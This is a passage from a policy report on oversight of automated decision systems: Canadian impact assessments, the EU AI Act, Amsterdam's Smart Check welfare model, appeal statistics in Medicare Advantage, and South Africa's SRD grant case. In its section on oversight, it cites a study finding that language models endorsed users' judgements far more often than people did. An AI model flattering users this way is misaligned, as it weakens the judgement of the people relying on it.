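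The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency and makes its leaders answerable for the choice. But it would be expensive for a small town, and it covers only government. Evidence gathered before launch can also be wrong, as Amsterdam later discovered.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada has the longest experience with compulsory assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into production, and to update it when the system's functions or scope change. The directive took effect in 2019, departments have had to comply since April 2020, and the government last amended it in 2025.

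The assessment is a questionnaire, which in 2024 had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The score places a system on one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguishes the levels by how reversible the system's effects are and how long they last, from reversible and brief to irreversible and perpetual.

Experts must review any system at level 2 or above. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including people from affected groups where possible. The head of the department must approve a level 3 system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level 4 system.

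Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and reporting enough safeguards lowers a system's risk score by 15%. A system at 58% then drops to about 49%, just under the 50% line between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the head of the department no longer has to approve the system, and a person no longer has to make the final decision.

Compliance was poor in the directive's early days, when Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. By 2024, when researchers at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools in federal use, the government had published only about 20 assessments. The directive does not cover every tool, so not every tool without a published assessment is a breach, but nobody outside government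 can tell how many are.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand systems that affect clients' cases. Nearly half of the assessments concern the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

### Article 27 and the American memorandum

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. This requirement does not cover most private employers. Before first use, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, whom the system will affect, what harms are likely, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harms occur. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority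 but does not need its approval.

The delay to the high-risk rules postpones the Article 27 duty to 2 December 2027, so there is no compliance to measure yet. In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver expects the duty to leave little room for public deliberation. Under the Act, experts mostly decide what level of risk is acceptable and how to trade one kind of fairness against another. Much of this decision-making takes place in standards bodies, where industry dominates, and a provider that follows the resulting standards is presumed to comply with the law.

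The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, replacing one from the Biden administration. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety or access to public services. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and appeals, and seek public feedback where appropriate. An agency must stop using any system for which it does not meet these requirements.

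However, an agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements. The agency must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary, so the check is mostly publicity. Agencies also report on their own compliance. Under the earlier memorandum, the budget office granted agencies extensions of up to a year for about 200 systems that affected rights or safety, which suggests that many were far from ready. The current memorandum does not bind companies or state governments, and a later administration can replace it as easily as this one replaced the earlier one.

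All of these rules require the written assessment in Green's first stage. None requires an elected body to vote on a system after hearing from the public, though the role of Canadian ministers at level 4 comes close.

### Prior approval in the United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI Bill that would ban the most dangerous uses and require high-risk systems to be approved before use. The Bill would create a new regulator, because no single body now coordinates the existing ones. The committee also wants strong sanctions for organisations whose AI damages human rights.

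Prior approval would reach further than the Canadian, European or American assessments, because a regulator could block a private lender's system before it had refused anyone a loan. It would also make the regulator a bottleneck. If 600 systems a year needed approval and each review took three people a month, the regulator would need 150 people for that work alone.

By its deadline to respond, the government had committed itself to none of this.

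### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the file to the city's investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would replace caseworkers in choosing which files to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by several news organisations, reports that the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

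The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and postcode. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The model predicted whether a file was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was partly subjective. More than half of the training files had that label, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

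The city then had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

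The model disadvantaged applicants without Dutch nationality on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

No adjustment could equalise all four, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in the data were worth investigating. If a model flagged half of those people and 30% of everyone else, whatever their nationality, innocent people in both groups would face the same risk of being flagged. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 29% of those on non-Dutch applicants.

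The city found that, by its chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with Western nationality. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The developers reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among files worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse among the remaining files. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants.

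### The Participation Council's objections and the pilot

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that profiling every applicant to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age and to the lack of democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site.

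The developers removed age and other variables but went ahead with the project. The elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, the month originally set for the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the city was informing the council, not asking it to vote.

During the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry for Smart Check, says that an employee checked each flagged file before an investigation and that another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

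The results disappointed the city, though accounts of them differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations, when its purpose was to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right files. It also found that the bias had reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city reports on its research site that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

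Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. The new bias is harder to explain, and the pilot may have been too small to show whether it was real. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 40 of 800 men and 49 of 800 women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but the difference would be only nine people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

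The project team wanted another 12 months. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who had advised the city, recommended ending the project because the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

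Caseworkers went back to choosing the files, with the biases the city had measured. A former developer, Loek Berkers, called this "a bit like no decision". Stopping a flawed system protects people from its errors, but the city still needed to fix the old process, and it repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

### What consultation changed

The Participation Council got variables removed from the model but could not prevent the pilot. An elected politician stopped it 20 months later, largely because of the discrimination the council had warned about. If the council's advice had been binding, the city would have saved money and kept applicants out of an experiment. The city might also never have tested its caseworkers for bias, though it could have done that without building a model.

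The city asked people what they thought of a fraud detector it had already designed. Advocates for claimants were more concerned about the cost of living and the paperwork needed to keep a benefit. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. If the city had consulted people in 2019, before it chose a target, the project could have been different.

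Smart Check might have passed even strict approval rules. By early 2023 the city had an assessment, a bias test and internal results showing a 20% gain in accuracy. An elected council that read this evidence could reasonably have approved the system. It would have done better to approve only a limited pilot with an automatic end date and failure criteria written in advance.

### Token, slow or captured

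Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no real power. They use the American planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation is in the middle, among the forms Arnstein called tokenism.

Amsterdam's arrangements show how weak that position can be. The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation found it was not working properly. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), does not mention Smart Check. A replacement followed a year later. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints the members, former members of the old council may not join, and the executive may ignore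 late advice. It must expressly consider advice that arrives on time but need not follow it. Letting the advisers force a vote in the elected council would be a modest improvement.

Delay can also hurt claimants. If a new system would prevent 300 wrongful refusals a month, a six-month approval process means that 1,800 people wrongly go without their benefit, at least for a while. This is a good reason to reserve full review for high-impact systems. But consultation doesn't have to take long. Amsterdam's new advisers get six weeks, which can be extended once by four weeks. The city worked on Smart Check for about four years.

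Capture is harder to prevent because a panel of laypeople depends on experts to explain the system, and the agency or supplier usually provides those experts. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests that such panels hear competing experts and work under a statutory mandate with a limited purpose and term. The public would debate the aims and limits of a system and leave most technical decisions to engineers.

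A fair vote can still produce an unfair result when the people affected are a small minority. About 35,000 of Amsterdam's more than 900,000 residents received welfare at the end of 2024, so their views would carry little weight in a citywide ballot. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises research in which benefit recipients were more wary of AI in welfare decisions than other people. Non-recipients also overestimated how much recipients would trust it. Even a right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly.

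Reserving seats for those affected helps, but they can still be outvoted. Minorities therefore also need rights that a majority cannot override. A Dutch court struck down the legislation behind the SyRI fraud-detection system even though parliament had approved it.

### Oversight as a working relationship

Formal powers are of little use if the people who notice a problem never speak to those who can fix it. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends less on one reviewer's skill than on how the professionals who use a system relate to each other, to its developers and to the people affected. A caseworker learns to recognise a bad recommendation partly by discussing difficult files with colleagues, but a score that looks certain can make that discussion seem unnecessary.

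Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. A caseworker who consults such a model instead of a colleague may therefore hear fewer objections, though the study was not about caseworkers. The theory as a whole lacks a direct test, but it fits the American child protection trial, where teams that discussed each report appeared to improve on the score.

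Managers also control the time and the cut-off. Suppose a caseworker notices that the model keeps flagging people who have just left a women's refuge because they had several addresses in a year. The developer can confirm the cause, and a refuge worker can explain why the moves are innocent, but only a manager can suspend that input the same day. An agency could bring these people together every month and publish how many of the problems they raised led to a change in the system.

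## How can people challenge a decision, and what follows if they win?

Suspending a faulty input protects future claimants, but people the system has already refused still have to contest the decision. Many drop out before they get an answer.

### From the letter to the remedy

In the earlier example, an agency refused a claimant's benefit because it counted her mother's savings as hers. Suppose the agency has wrongly refused 1,000 people, for this and other reasons, and 900 of them read the refusal. The other 100 have moved or never open the online account where the letter was sent. The agency could reach some of them by texting them and then phoning those who do not respond.

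Perhaps 600 of the 900 realise the decision is wrong. Clear reasons in the notice and free advice for people who struggle with official letters both raise this number.

Only 300 people file a challenge. Some of the others miss the deadline, and some fear that complaining will trigger an investigation. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) add in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that people on low incomes often cannot pay a lawyer or take time off from work or caring for relatives. The agency could let people file in one phone call, ask only which fact is wrong, and continue any existing payment until it answers.

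Another 100 give up while they wait, or when the agency asks for documents that are hard to get. An extra stage can also make people give up. In 2013 Britain began to require benefit claimants to ask the department to reconsider before they could go to a tribunal. Within two years, tribunal appeals had fallen by more than two thirds, though this was partly because there were fewer disability assessments. An agency can keep people from dropping out between stages by forwarding every challenge it rejects to an independent body.

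With these invented figures, 200 of the 1,000 get a fresh decision. If filing by phone raised challenges from 300 to 480 and two thirds of challengers still persisted, 320 would get one.

A new reviewer who does not answer to the original reviewer's manager should reconsider the case, and must be able to consider new evidence. Landau and colleagues argue that if the legal test is whether care is medically necessary, a patient must be able to rely on relevant factors that the software left out. They also want agencies to keep each version of a system so that staff can reproduce the original result. Otherwise, if the current version approves a claim that an earlier one denied, staff cannot tell whether the earlier version was wrong or the claimant's data has changed.

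If the claimant wins, the agency should pay the arrears, correct her record and inform any organisation that received the incorrect version. It should also record why she won, not just that the appeal was allowed. If it notes that staff had not checked who owned the money in a joint account, for example, it can look for other people with the same problem.

### How often people appeal and win

Some of the best data come from Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. The plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve care in advance. Insurers increasingly use AI to review requests, but the published figures do not separate denials that involved software from other denials.

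The latest analysis is *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. It covers the largest insurers in 2025, which denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the appeal rate has to come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). That analysis covers more insurers, so the success rates for 2024 and 2025 are not comparable.

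In 2024 insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, about 470,000, and left about 3.6 million unchallenged. They won at least partly in 80.7% of the appeals.

The rates vary greatly by type of care. The table combines the 2024 totals with the US health department inspector general's findings on care after a hospital stay, as compiled in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

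| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Patients appealed 18% of skilled nursing denials and won 95% of those appeals, so about 17% of the denials were reversed. Traditional Medicare pays about $16,000 for such a stay. An insurer can lose almost every appeal and still avoid paying for most of the stays it denies, so appeals alone give it little financial reason to get the first decision right. These figures do not prove that insurers wrongly deny care on purpose, and insurers will have paid for cheaper care for some of these patients.

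A successful challenge does not undo all the harm of a denial. Initial denials delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they remain in hospital.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a similar route. Users have at least six months to challenge a moderation decision free of charge through the platform's own complaint system. According to figures the European Commission published in early 2026, users had challenged about 165 million decisions since 2024, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so users contest only a small share.

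A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body at little or no cost, and the platform pays the fee if the user wins. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. But their rulings do not bind the platform, which would be a serious weakness in a dispute over a benefit or medical care.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

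Suppose a system refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 20% of those wrongly refused appeal and 2% of the others do, the appeal body receives 200 justified appeals and 180 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it overturns 200 of the 380 refusals it reviews, or 53%. But only 10% of all refusals were wrong, and 800 wrong refusals stand because nobody appealed them.

Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *b* the share of correctly refused people who appeal. A perfect appeal body then has a success rate of

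*ae* / (*ae* + *b*(1 − *e*)).

This equals *e* only if both groups are equally likely to appeal. Each row below changes the example in one way.

| Change | Appeals | Success rate | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 53% | 800 |
| Only 500 refusals are wrong | 290 | 34% | 400 |
| 60% of those wrongly refused appeal | 780 | 77% | 400 |
| 60% of both groups appeal | 6,000 | 10% | 400 |
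| The appeal body misses half of the errors | 380 | 26% | 900 |

In three of these rows, 400 wrong refusals stand, yet the success rate ranges from 10% to 77%. It may therefore be wrong to cite a low success rate as evidence of accurate decisions, or a high one as evidence of mass error.

The success rate of appeals is easily confused with the error rate of the original decisions. In a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs alleged that nH Predict, software from its subsidiary naviHealth, had a 90% error rate because patients won about 90% of their appeals. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions. The company's record on appeals is still poor. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the inspector general's report on skilled nursing, found that insurers overturned 97%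 of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. The inspector general did not treat 97% as an error rate, but concluded that some patients had initially been refused necessary care and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

Estimating an error rate requires a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general examined such a sample from 2019, made up of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from 15 of the largest insurers (American Physical Therapy Association [APTA], 2022). The inspector general found that 13% of the denied authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules (HHS OIG, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*).

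In the same year, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to KFF. About 6% of denials were therefore reversed, although about 13% were wrong. Even if every reversal corrected one of those errors, about half of the wrong denials stood.

Some reversals also occur when the first decision was reasonable. A doctor may send a document on appeal that was missing from the original request. KFF points out that an insurer may also give in to keep the case from an independent reviewer, because losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes to that reviewer automatically. This may help explain why patients win more often in Medicare Advantage than in the other insurance programmes KFF studied, which forward nothing automatically and had success rates of 43% and 47%.

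### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

An appeal body that hardly ever overturns a refusal may be repeating the original mistake. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income, and it now pays R370 a month, about US$23. People apply online, and software compares their details with government databases and checks their bank accounts. The software mostly applies fixed rules rather than AI, but a more advanced system would raise the same legal problem.

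The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. High Court judge Twala (2025) ruled largely in their favour in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The databases were out of date, so people could lose the grant because of an old job or student loan. The bank check counted every deposit as income. If a neighbour sent an applicant R700 to buy the neighbour's groceries, the applicant exceeded the R624 monthly limit.

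Applicants could appeal within 90 days, but only online and without any new evidence. The applicant with the neighbour's R700 could not submit a letter from the neighbour on appeal, and the original application had no place to upload one. The government conceded in court that this appeal was too narrow.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the challengers' claims that the database checks wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals fail. No court has confirmed these figures. If an appeal applies the same checks to the same data, a 99% failure rate is almost no evidence of whether the refusals were right.

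In January 2025 Twala declared both automated checks unconstitutional, along with the online-only application and the ban on new evidence. The order defines income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. Twala accepted that a publicly funded grant needs safeguards against fraud, but found that these were meant to save money by keeping eligible people out.

The government argued that bank checks were the most reliable way to test the means of millions of people, and that counting only regular income would cost up to R60 billion a year. By the time of the appeal, it warned that the court's whole order, which also requires a plan to raise the grant, could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to allAfrica's *South Africa*. The order also leaves the agency with little except applicants' own declarations and a questionnaire, which makes fraud easier. A less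 drastic solution would be to keep the bank check but let applicants explain a deposit before the agency refuses them. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, likewise concludes that such automation is not inherently unlawful but needs monitoring.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment three months later (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About eight million people receive the grant, and the government has put its plan for a permanent replacement on hold until the court rules. Under South African law, an appeal normally suspends the order under challenge. Here, the suspension works against the people it usually protects, because applicants who won in January 2025 are still waiting to benefit from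 that earlier ruling.

### Routes to compensation

Reversing a refusal does not compensate the person for the harm it caused in the meantime. In the EU, Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial or non-financial damage from a breach of the regulation. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the person must prove damage and show that the breach caused it, though the damage need not be serious.

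This helps only if the wrong decision also breached data protection law. A tenant who lost her benefit because an agency put a stranger's wages on her file has a good claim, since the GDPR requires accurate data. The claimant with the joint account has a weaker one, because the balance was accurate and the agency misapplied the savings rule. She would probably have to rely on national law on the liability of public bodies, which often requires proof of fault.

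Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article provides no compensation and no right to have the decision reconsidered. Most duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027, so until then complaints can cover little beyond banned practices and the few duties already in force.

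The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. People affected rarely have the logs they need to prove the fault or its link to the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

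A new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. But it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it will not compensate someone for a lost benefit or job unless the decision caused a recognised psychological illness.

Suing alone over a €500 loss makes no sense if a lawyer costs €3,000. If 5,000 people bring one case that costs €300,000, each pays €60. Since 2023, EU law has let approved consumer organisations seek compensation from businesses for many people at once, including for breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. Benefit claimants cannot use this route against a public agency, and workers generally cannot use it against an employer. They depend on national rules, such as those that allowed Australia's Robodebt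 class action. In Michigan, people whom the MiDAS software had wrongly accused of fraud could seek damages from the state only after the state's supreme court allowed the claim in 2022. The state then settled for $20 million.

### Should the provider or the deployer pay?

Under the GDPR, the person affected usually claims compensation from the deployer, because it decides why and how to use the data. If the provider also handles the data and both are responsible for the damage, the person can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. A provider that only sells software and never handles the data is normally not liable under Article 82.

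The AI Act instead makes the provider responsible for design, testing and instructions, and the deployer responsible for using the system as instructed, assigning competent reviewers and supplying suitable input data where it controls that data. A deployer that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose also takes on the provider's duties.

A provider should answer for a matching rule that confuses people with the same surname, and a deployer for using an outdated database or giving reviewers three minutes per case. If a provider recommends a cut-off score and the agency adopts it without testing, both are at fault. The person affected cannot be expected to know which of these happened. Specialists face this uncertainty too. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 14 experts in regulating and designing AI, found that assigning responsibility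 was one of the main obstacles to making decisions contestable.

A sensible rule would let people bring their whole claim against the deployer, which they can identify, and leave the deployer to recover money from the provider under their contract. This works only if the deployer can negotiate a contract that allows recovery, and a small council buying from a large technology company may not be able to. In those cases, it would help to let people claim directly against the provider. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, pursue a discrimination claim against the recruitment software supplier Workday, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent.

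### Correcting decisions that nobody challenged

Individual appeals are a poor way to discover a fault that affects many people. Suppose 150 of the 200 justified appeals in the earlier example concern joint accounts, and the agency divides them among 50 appeal officers. Each officer sees three, corrects those decisions and moves on to other cases. Robodebt continued for years while claimants won individual cases.

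An audit could find the fault sooner. If the agency re-examines 400 of the 10,000 refusals at random, it should find about 40 errors. If 30 of these involve joint accounts, roughly 750 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong for that reason, though with such a small sample the true number could be from about 500 to 1,000. If it is 750 and the agency reopens every refusal that involved a joint account, 250 errors of other kinds remain. If 20% of the people affected by those errors appeal, 200 wrong refusals stand, compared with 800 when the agency relies on appeals alone.

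Britain's pensions department has corrected mistakes without waiting for claims. Since 2021 it has searched its records for people it had underpaid in state pension, mainly married women, widows and people over 80, and has found more than 100,000. The work took years, partly because staff had to check many files by hand.

Automatic correction has limits. The agency can find every joint account in its records, but only the claimants can tell it who owns the money. It would still have to write to them, and some would not reply. Reopening thousands of files also takes staff away from new claims. And an audit of common faults will miss a mistake that affects only one person, so that person still needs a right of appeal.

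### Designing systems that people can challenge

"Contestability by design" is the idea that developers should prepare for challenges before they build a system. Landau and colleagues recommend choosing a technique that the people affected can understand, testing the appeal process on real cases before launch, and writing these requirements into the contract so that a supplier cannot block a challenge by claiming a trade secret. Agencies should also monitor the number and type of challenges, and be able to abandon a system that people cannot contest effectively.

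A low number of challenges may mean that the appeal process is too difficult, so an agency should compare the number with the results of an audit before it concludes that the system works.

Schmude and colleagues asked their experts to consider a French welfare agency's fraud detection algorithm from the perspectives of the agency and a fictional claimant flagged by the algorithm. The experts distinguished between challenges in court and outside it, and between individual and collective action. The South African case was a collective challenge in court, where people could contest the regulations themselves, whereas someone appealing individually could only ask the agency to apply them again. The experts also warned that explanations and appeals achieve little if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values they are meant to serve. For example, even a perfect appeal process would not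 help people who are correctly excluded under a harsh rule.

Making appeals easier can also create too many of them. Landau and colleagues call for research on what happens when AI floods agencies with submissions. If people could use a language model to write an appeal in a minute, 60% of both groups in the earlier example might do so. The appeal body would then receive 6,000 cases instead of 380, and people with good cases would wait longer. But the number of uncorrected wrong refusals would halve, from 800 to 400. Charging a fee would reduce the workload by deterring the poorest applicants. It would be fairer to deal first with appeals that identify a specific factual error.

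### Why procedure matters to people who lose

Most people who challenge a decision would lose, and rightly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research to argue that people are more willing to accept a decision against them if the authority explains it, listens to them and treats them neutrally and with respect. Accuracy alone does not secure that acceptance, so Abiri wants an impartial review that can change the rule behind a decision as well as the decision itself.

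An agency has a practical reason to hear weak cases properly, because someone who understands why they were refused is less likely to keep appealing or to distrust the next decision.

The same research also gives reason for caution, because having a say can make a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot affect the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students worked towards targets that an experimenter had set. Those who could give their opinion beforehand thought the procedure fairest. But those who could speak only after the target was fixed, when they could no longer change it, still thought the procedure fairer than those who had no say did.

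An appeal process can make people feel better without correcting any mistakes. An agency that judges its appeals by a satisfaction survey could get good scores from people it wrongly refused, first in the original decision and again on appeal. It would learn more by having outside experts re-examine a random sample of rejected appeals.

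## When do the principles conflict with efficiency, and how can the conflict be settled?

Paying outside experts to re-examine rejected appeals costs money, and the staff who pull the files for them could be deciding new claims. Every safeguard takes some money or staff time, so critics often call safeguards inefficient. But "efficient" can mean cheaper, faster or more accurate, and a safeguard may improve one of these while worsening another. Phoning claimants before refusing their claims costs the agency more and takes longer, but caseworkers make fewer mistakes.

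Cost, speed and accuracy can also conflict when nobody has added a safeguard. An agency that cuts its staff saves money but makes people wait longer. Software may answer every claim within a minute, but if it wrongly refuses 6% of valid claims where officials refused 3%, some of the money it saves will be spent on appeals, and wrongly refused claimants who never appeal will go without what they were entitled to.

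### Where automation shortened the wait

Delay harms people too, including those a safeguard is meant to protect. A claimant who waits six weeks for a benefit of €900 a month will eventually get the arrears, but may have borrowed at high interest to pay the rent. If an extra check adds five days to each of 10,000 claims, and 9,000 of them are valid, people entitled to the money wait an extra 45,000 days in total.

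American regulators have started to treat slow answers to prior authorization requests as a harm in itself. Undark (2026) reports that deadlines for these answers took effect on 1 January 2026 for most public-sector health plans. The federal rule allows 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for others.

Since 2006 the US Social Security Administration has used a predictive model to identify disability claims that are very likely to succeed and easy to document, and examiners decide these first. In a New England pilot, the agency reported that these claims took an average of 11 days, when an initial decision usually took nearly three months. That comparison overstates the model's effect, because easy claims would have been quicker than average anyway. Still, claims that the model does not select join the ordinary queue, so nobody loses a benefit because of a low score.

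Canada's immigration department uses software that can find routine visitor visa applicants eligible but cannot refuse anyone. In 2022, the department reported that it assessed routine applications 87% faster with the software. The department's figure covers only the assessment, not the applicant's whole wait, and does not show whether people with complicated applications also got an answer sooner.

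Both systems speed up favourable decisions and leave refusals to people, so here speed and bounded authority fit together well.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In the United States, a recent attempt to cut spending has slowed decisions down. Traditional Medicare, the part of the programme that the government runs itself, had almost never required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the federal agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began requiring approval in six states for services it considers vulnerable to fraud and waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Under this pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private companies, mostly technology firms, review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. A clinician must review every denial.

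The first study of its effects, published in October, compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Over six months, steroid injections fell 15% below the level expected from trends elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which is good evidence that the approval requirement caused the drop. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second.

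Hannah Neprash, the lead author, says the study cannot show whether the care that patients missed was wasteful or necessary. If patients needed the injections, any savings came from leaving them in pain. Michael Barnett, a physician and co-author, says in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that doctors may be adapting quickly, in which case the extra work would change little about who gets care. The researchers have not yet measured the pilot's effect on Medicare's spending or on doctors' workload.

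The pilot's effect on speed is easier to see. The companies were supposed to answer within three days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases still awaited a decision letter, some after 23 days. Three weeks later, it wrote to Zyter after learning that doctors and patients in Arizona had received no decision letters. EFF (2026), the digital rights group that sued for these records, found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Senator Cantwell's office (2026) reports that waits for an answer averaged 15 to 20 days at the University of Washington's hospitals, where almost 100 patients were waiting for injections.

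EFF and Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, both criticize the pilot, and most of these figures come from its first few months. Genzeon said it had resolved most causes of its backlog, and Zyter said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. The companies blamed a rushed start and technical faults, so the delays are not evidence that clinician review of denials is slow. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. In June, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) objected that CMS had not yet released comprehensive data, which outsiders need to judge how typical the worst waits were.

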